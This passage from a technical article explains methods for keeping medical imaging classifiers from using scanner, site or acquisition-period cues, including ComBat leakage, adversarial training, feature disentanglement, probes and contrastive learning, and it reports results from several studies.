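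Fitting ComBat only on the training folds is necessary but does not always prevent leakage. Saqib and Horovitz trained classifiers to recognise Parkinson's disease in brain scans of 372 people from 11 scanners. Their best classifier had a test AUC of 0.90 when ComBat used each person's diagnosis, and 0.55 when it did not. In the version that used diagnoses, they fitted ComBat on training scans only, but had to enter the test patients' diagnoses to correct the test scans.

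The formula shows how the answer gets in. If β̂ is the estimated effect of disease on a feature, the corrected value for a sick patient is

Y* = (Y − α̂ − β̂ − γ̂) / δ̂ + α̂ + β̂

Entering "sick" instead of "healthy" therefore changes the same scan's value by β̂(1 − 1/δ̂). If the disease effect is 3 and the scanner doubles the spread (δ̂ = 2), the label alone adds 1.5. If the developer corrects only the shift, δ̂ is 1 and the entered diagnosis doesn't change the value. Murchan and colleagues found that correcting shifts alone hid the tissue's source about as well as the full correction, so this simpler version is worth testing on confounded data.

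Nieto and colleagues propose a different solution, PrettYharmonize, which corrects each new scan once for every possible diagnosis, as if that diagnosis were true. A second model then combines the resulting predictions. In simulated data that contained only site effects, the method cut balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the ideal of 50%.

Its results on real data are harder to interpret. In the sepsis task, it reached an AUC of 0.86 when site and death were strongly linked, but only 0.71 when they were not. The test data had the same link, so the higher AUC may partly reflect the site. A matched test set would show whether it does.

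If a scanner is absent from the training data, its shift has not been estimated. One solution is to scan a phantom or the same volunteers on every machine, which measures the scanner effect separately from any disease. Nieto and colleagues note that this is costly and that equipment changes over time. It is usually too late to do this for past acquisition periods, because the hospital has since scrapped the scanner.

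### Training a network to ignore the period

Adversarial training builds the correction into the network. An encoder turns the image into features z. One classifier uses z to predict the disease and another uses it to predict the period. The encoder tries to help the first and defeat the second, which amounts to minimising

L = L_disease − λ × L_period

while the period classifier keeps trying to lower its own loss. The number λ sets how strongly the encoder works against it. In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the period classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction on its way back, so a change that would have made the period easier to recognise makes it harder. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) adds such a layer to existing foundation models to suppress signs of the hospital.

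Feature disentanglement gives the period its own place instead. The encoder divides its features into z₁, which predicts the disease, and z₂, which predicts the period. Training minimises the two prediction losses plus λ × D(z₁, z₂), where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. There are several choices for D:

- **Distance correlation** checks whether pairs of images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. It is zero only if the two parts are independent.
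- **Mutual information** measures how much one part reveals about the other. A separate network has to estimate it during training.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** measures how much the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂ differ.

Müller and Berens compared these methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the source of the oversampling results for lung fluid and drusen. They also used handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut. The 95% link in each training set gives a phi of 0.90. The AUCs below come from test images in which the link was reversed. The last two columns show how often a new classifier recovered the shortcut from the features used for diagnosis, where guessing would give 50%.

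| Method | AUC, lung fluid | AUC, drusen | Patient's sex recovered | Image filter recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 84% |
| Oversampling by cell | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial + oversampling | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + oversampling | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 55% |
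| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 53% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 88% |
| MMD + oversampling | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 96% |

For lung fluid, distance correlation barely helped, either alone or when added to oversampling. For drusen, where the shortcut imitated acquisition noise, combining the two methods raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more stable across training runs. The methods ranked similarly on the digits, where the AUC was 0.88 after ordinary training and 0.98 with the combination.

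If disease and shortcut are linked in the training data, accurate features for each must be linked as well, and penalizing that link pushes the network to distort one of them. Oversampling removes the link first, so the network can satisfy the penalty without distorting either. This probably explains why distance correlation needs to be combined with oversampling.

Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler cause may be that two identical copies of the same features have identical distributions, so they satisfy the MMD penalty perfectly while depending on each other completely.

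Müller and Berens also varied the share of training images that followed the shortcut. For digits, no method helped much at shares up to 85% (phi = 0.70). For drusen, clear gains began at about 90% and reached 40 to 50 percentage points at 98%. For lung fluid, several methods helped between 70% and 85%, but adversarial training became less effective above 90% unless the researchers combined it with oversampling.

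Mutual information worked well without oversampling but was slow, taking 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with oversampling. All these tests involved one known shortcut at a time, and none involved acquisition date. Suppressing one cue may also lead a network to use another that nobody recorded.

### When a probe cannot find the scanner

Developers often check a correction by training a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the scanner from the corrected features. If the probe succeeds, the features still contain information about the scanner, but that information may also remain when the probe fails, because a different probe or more data might recover it.

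Suppose two features each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. On the old scanner they always have the same sign, and on the new one they always have opposite signs. Each feature has the same average and spread on both scanners, so ComBat changes nothing. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the features, has an AUC of 0.5 for identifying the scanner. But the product of the two features always identifies the scanner, and a neural network can learn to compute it. Murchan and colleagues suspect that such interactions explain the one combination in which the tissue's source remained recognisable after ComBat.

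Adversarial training has the same weakness, because the encoder only has to make one probe, the period classifier, fail. In the benchmark, Müller and Berens used a new probe based on the 30 most similar images, and it still recovered the image filter 76% of the time after adversarial training.

A developer should therefore try several kinds of probe, including a nonlinear one, and train each within a single diagnosis so that it can't infer the scanner from the disease. Even these probes show only what the features contain, not how the model uses them, so only a matched test set can measure the harm directly. For example, with MMD and oversampling, the filter could still be recovered 96% of the time, yet the model had an AUC of 0.93 when the link was reversed.

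### Pulling matched images together

Contrastive learning works on pairs of images. It moves the features of images with the same diagnosis closer together and pushes those with different diagnoses apart. *SpurCon* adds weights to the pairs that it pulls together:

- same patient and diagnosis, different shortcut: weight 4
- same patient, diagnosis and shortcut: weight 2
- same diagnosis, different patient: weight 1

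Pairs of images that differ in little besides the shortcut train the network most directly to ignore it. The method leaves a pretrained encoder unchanged and trains only a small network on top of it. It also needs few shortcut labels. An expert labels ten images in each combination of diagnosis and shortcut, and the program gives every other image the label of the group it most resembles.

The main medical test was detecting a collapsed lung in CheXpert, with tubes and other support devices as the shortcut. The shortcut predicted the correct label for about 98% of the training images in each class. A simple classifier on the pretrained features had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Reweighting the images by group raised it to 71.0%, and SpurCon reached 73.0%. On skin images with rulers as the shortcut, reweighting gave 58.6% and SpurCon 65.0%.

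Most of the improvement therefore came from reweighting, which SpurCon also uses in its final classifier. SpurCon's larger advantage over methods such as Just Train Twice is less informative because those methods used a different pretrained network.

Applying this to acquisition periods would require patients with the same diagnosis in both periods, such as people with a chronic disease whom a hospital scanned before and after it replaced a machine. Matched images are easier to get in pathology, because a laboratory can scan one slide on several machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) concludes that such images are a practical resource for improving foundation models after initial training.

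### An earlier method that needs no period labels

Spectral decoupling, which Pohjonen and colleagues brought to medical imaging in 2022, works without anyone having to identify the shortcut. It penalizes the square of the network's raw score, before the score is converted to a probability. This discourages extreme confidence, so a network that has learned one easy cue can still reduce its loss by using other features.

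On images with an artificial shortcut, the method raised accuracy from 75% to 84%, close to the 88% achieved by networks trained without the shortcut. But the researchers had tuned the settings on the test set, and small changes to those settings removed much of the benefit. On prostate slides from the outside hospital, accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

Spectral decoupling failed on a dataset confounded by both source and period. Pohjonen and colleagues first trained COVID-19 detectors on infected and uninfected patients from similar sources in Valencia. They then added the older PadChest controls, which increased the number of training images more than tenfold. On external images, the AUC fell by almost the same amount, about 0.07, with and without spectral decoupling, although the paper contradicts itself on which version scored higher. The researchers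 concluded that developers still have to remove obvious misleading correlations from the training data.
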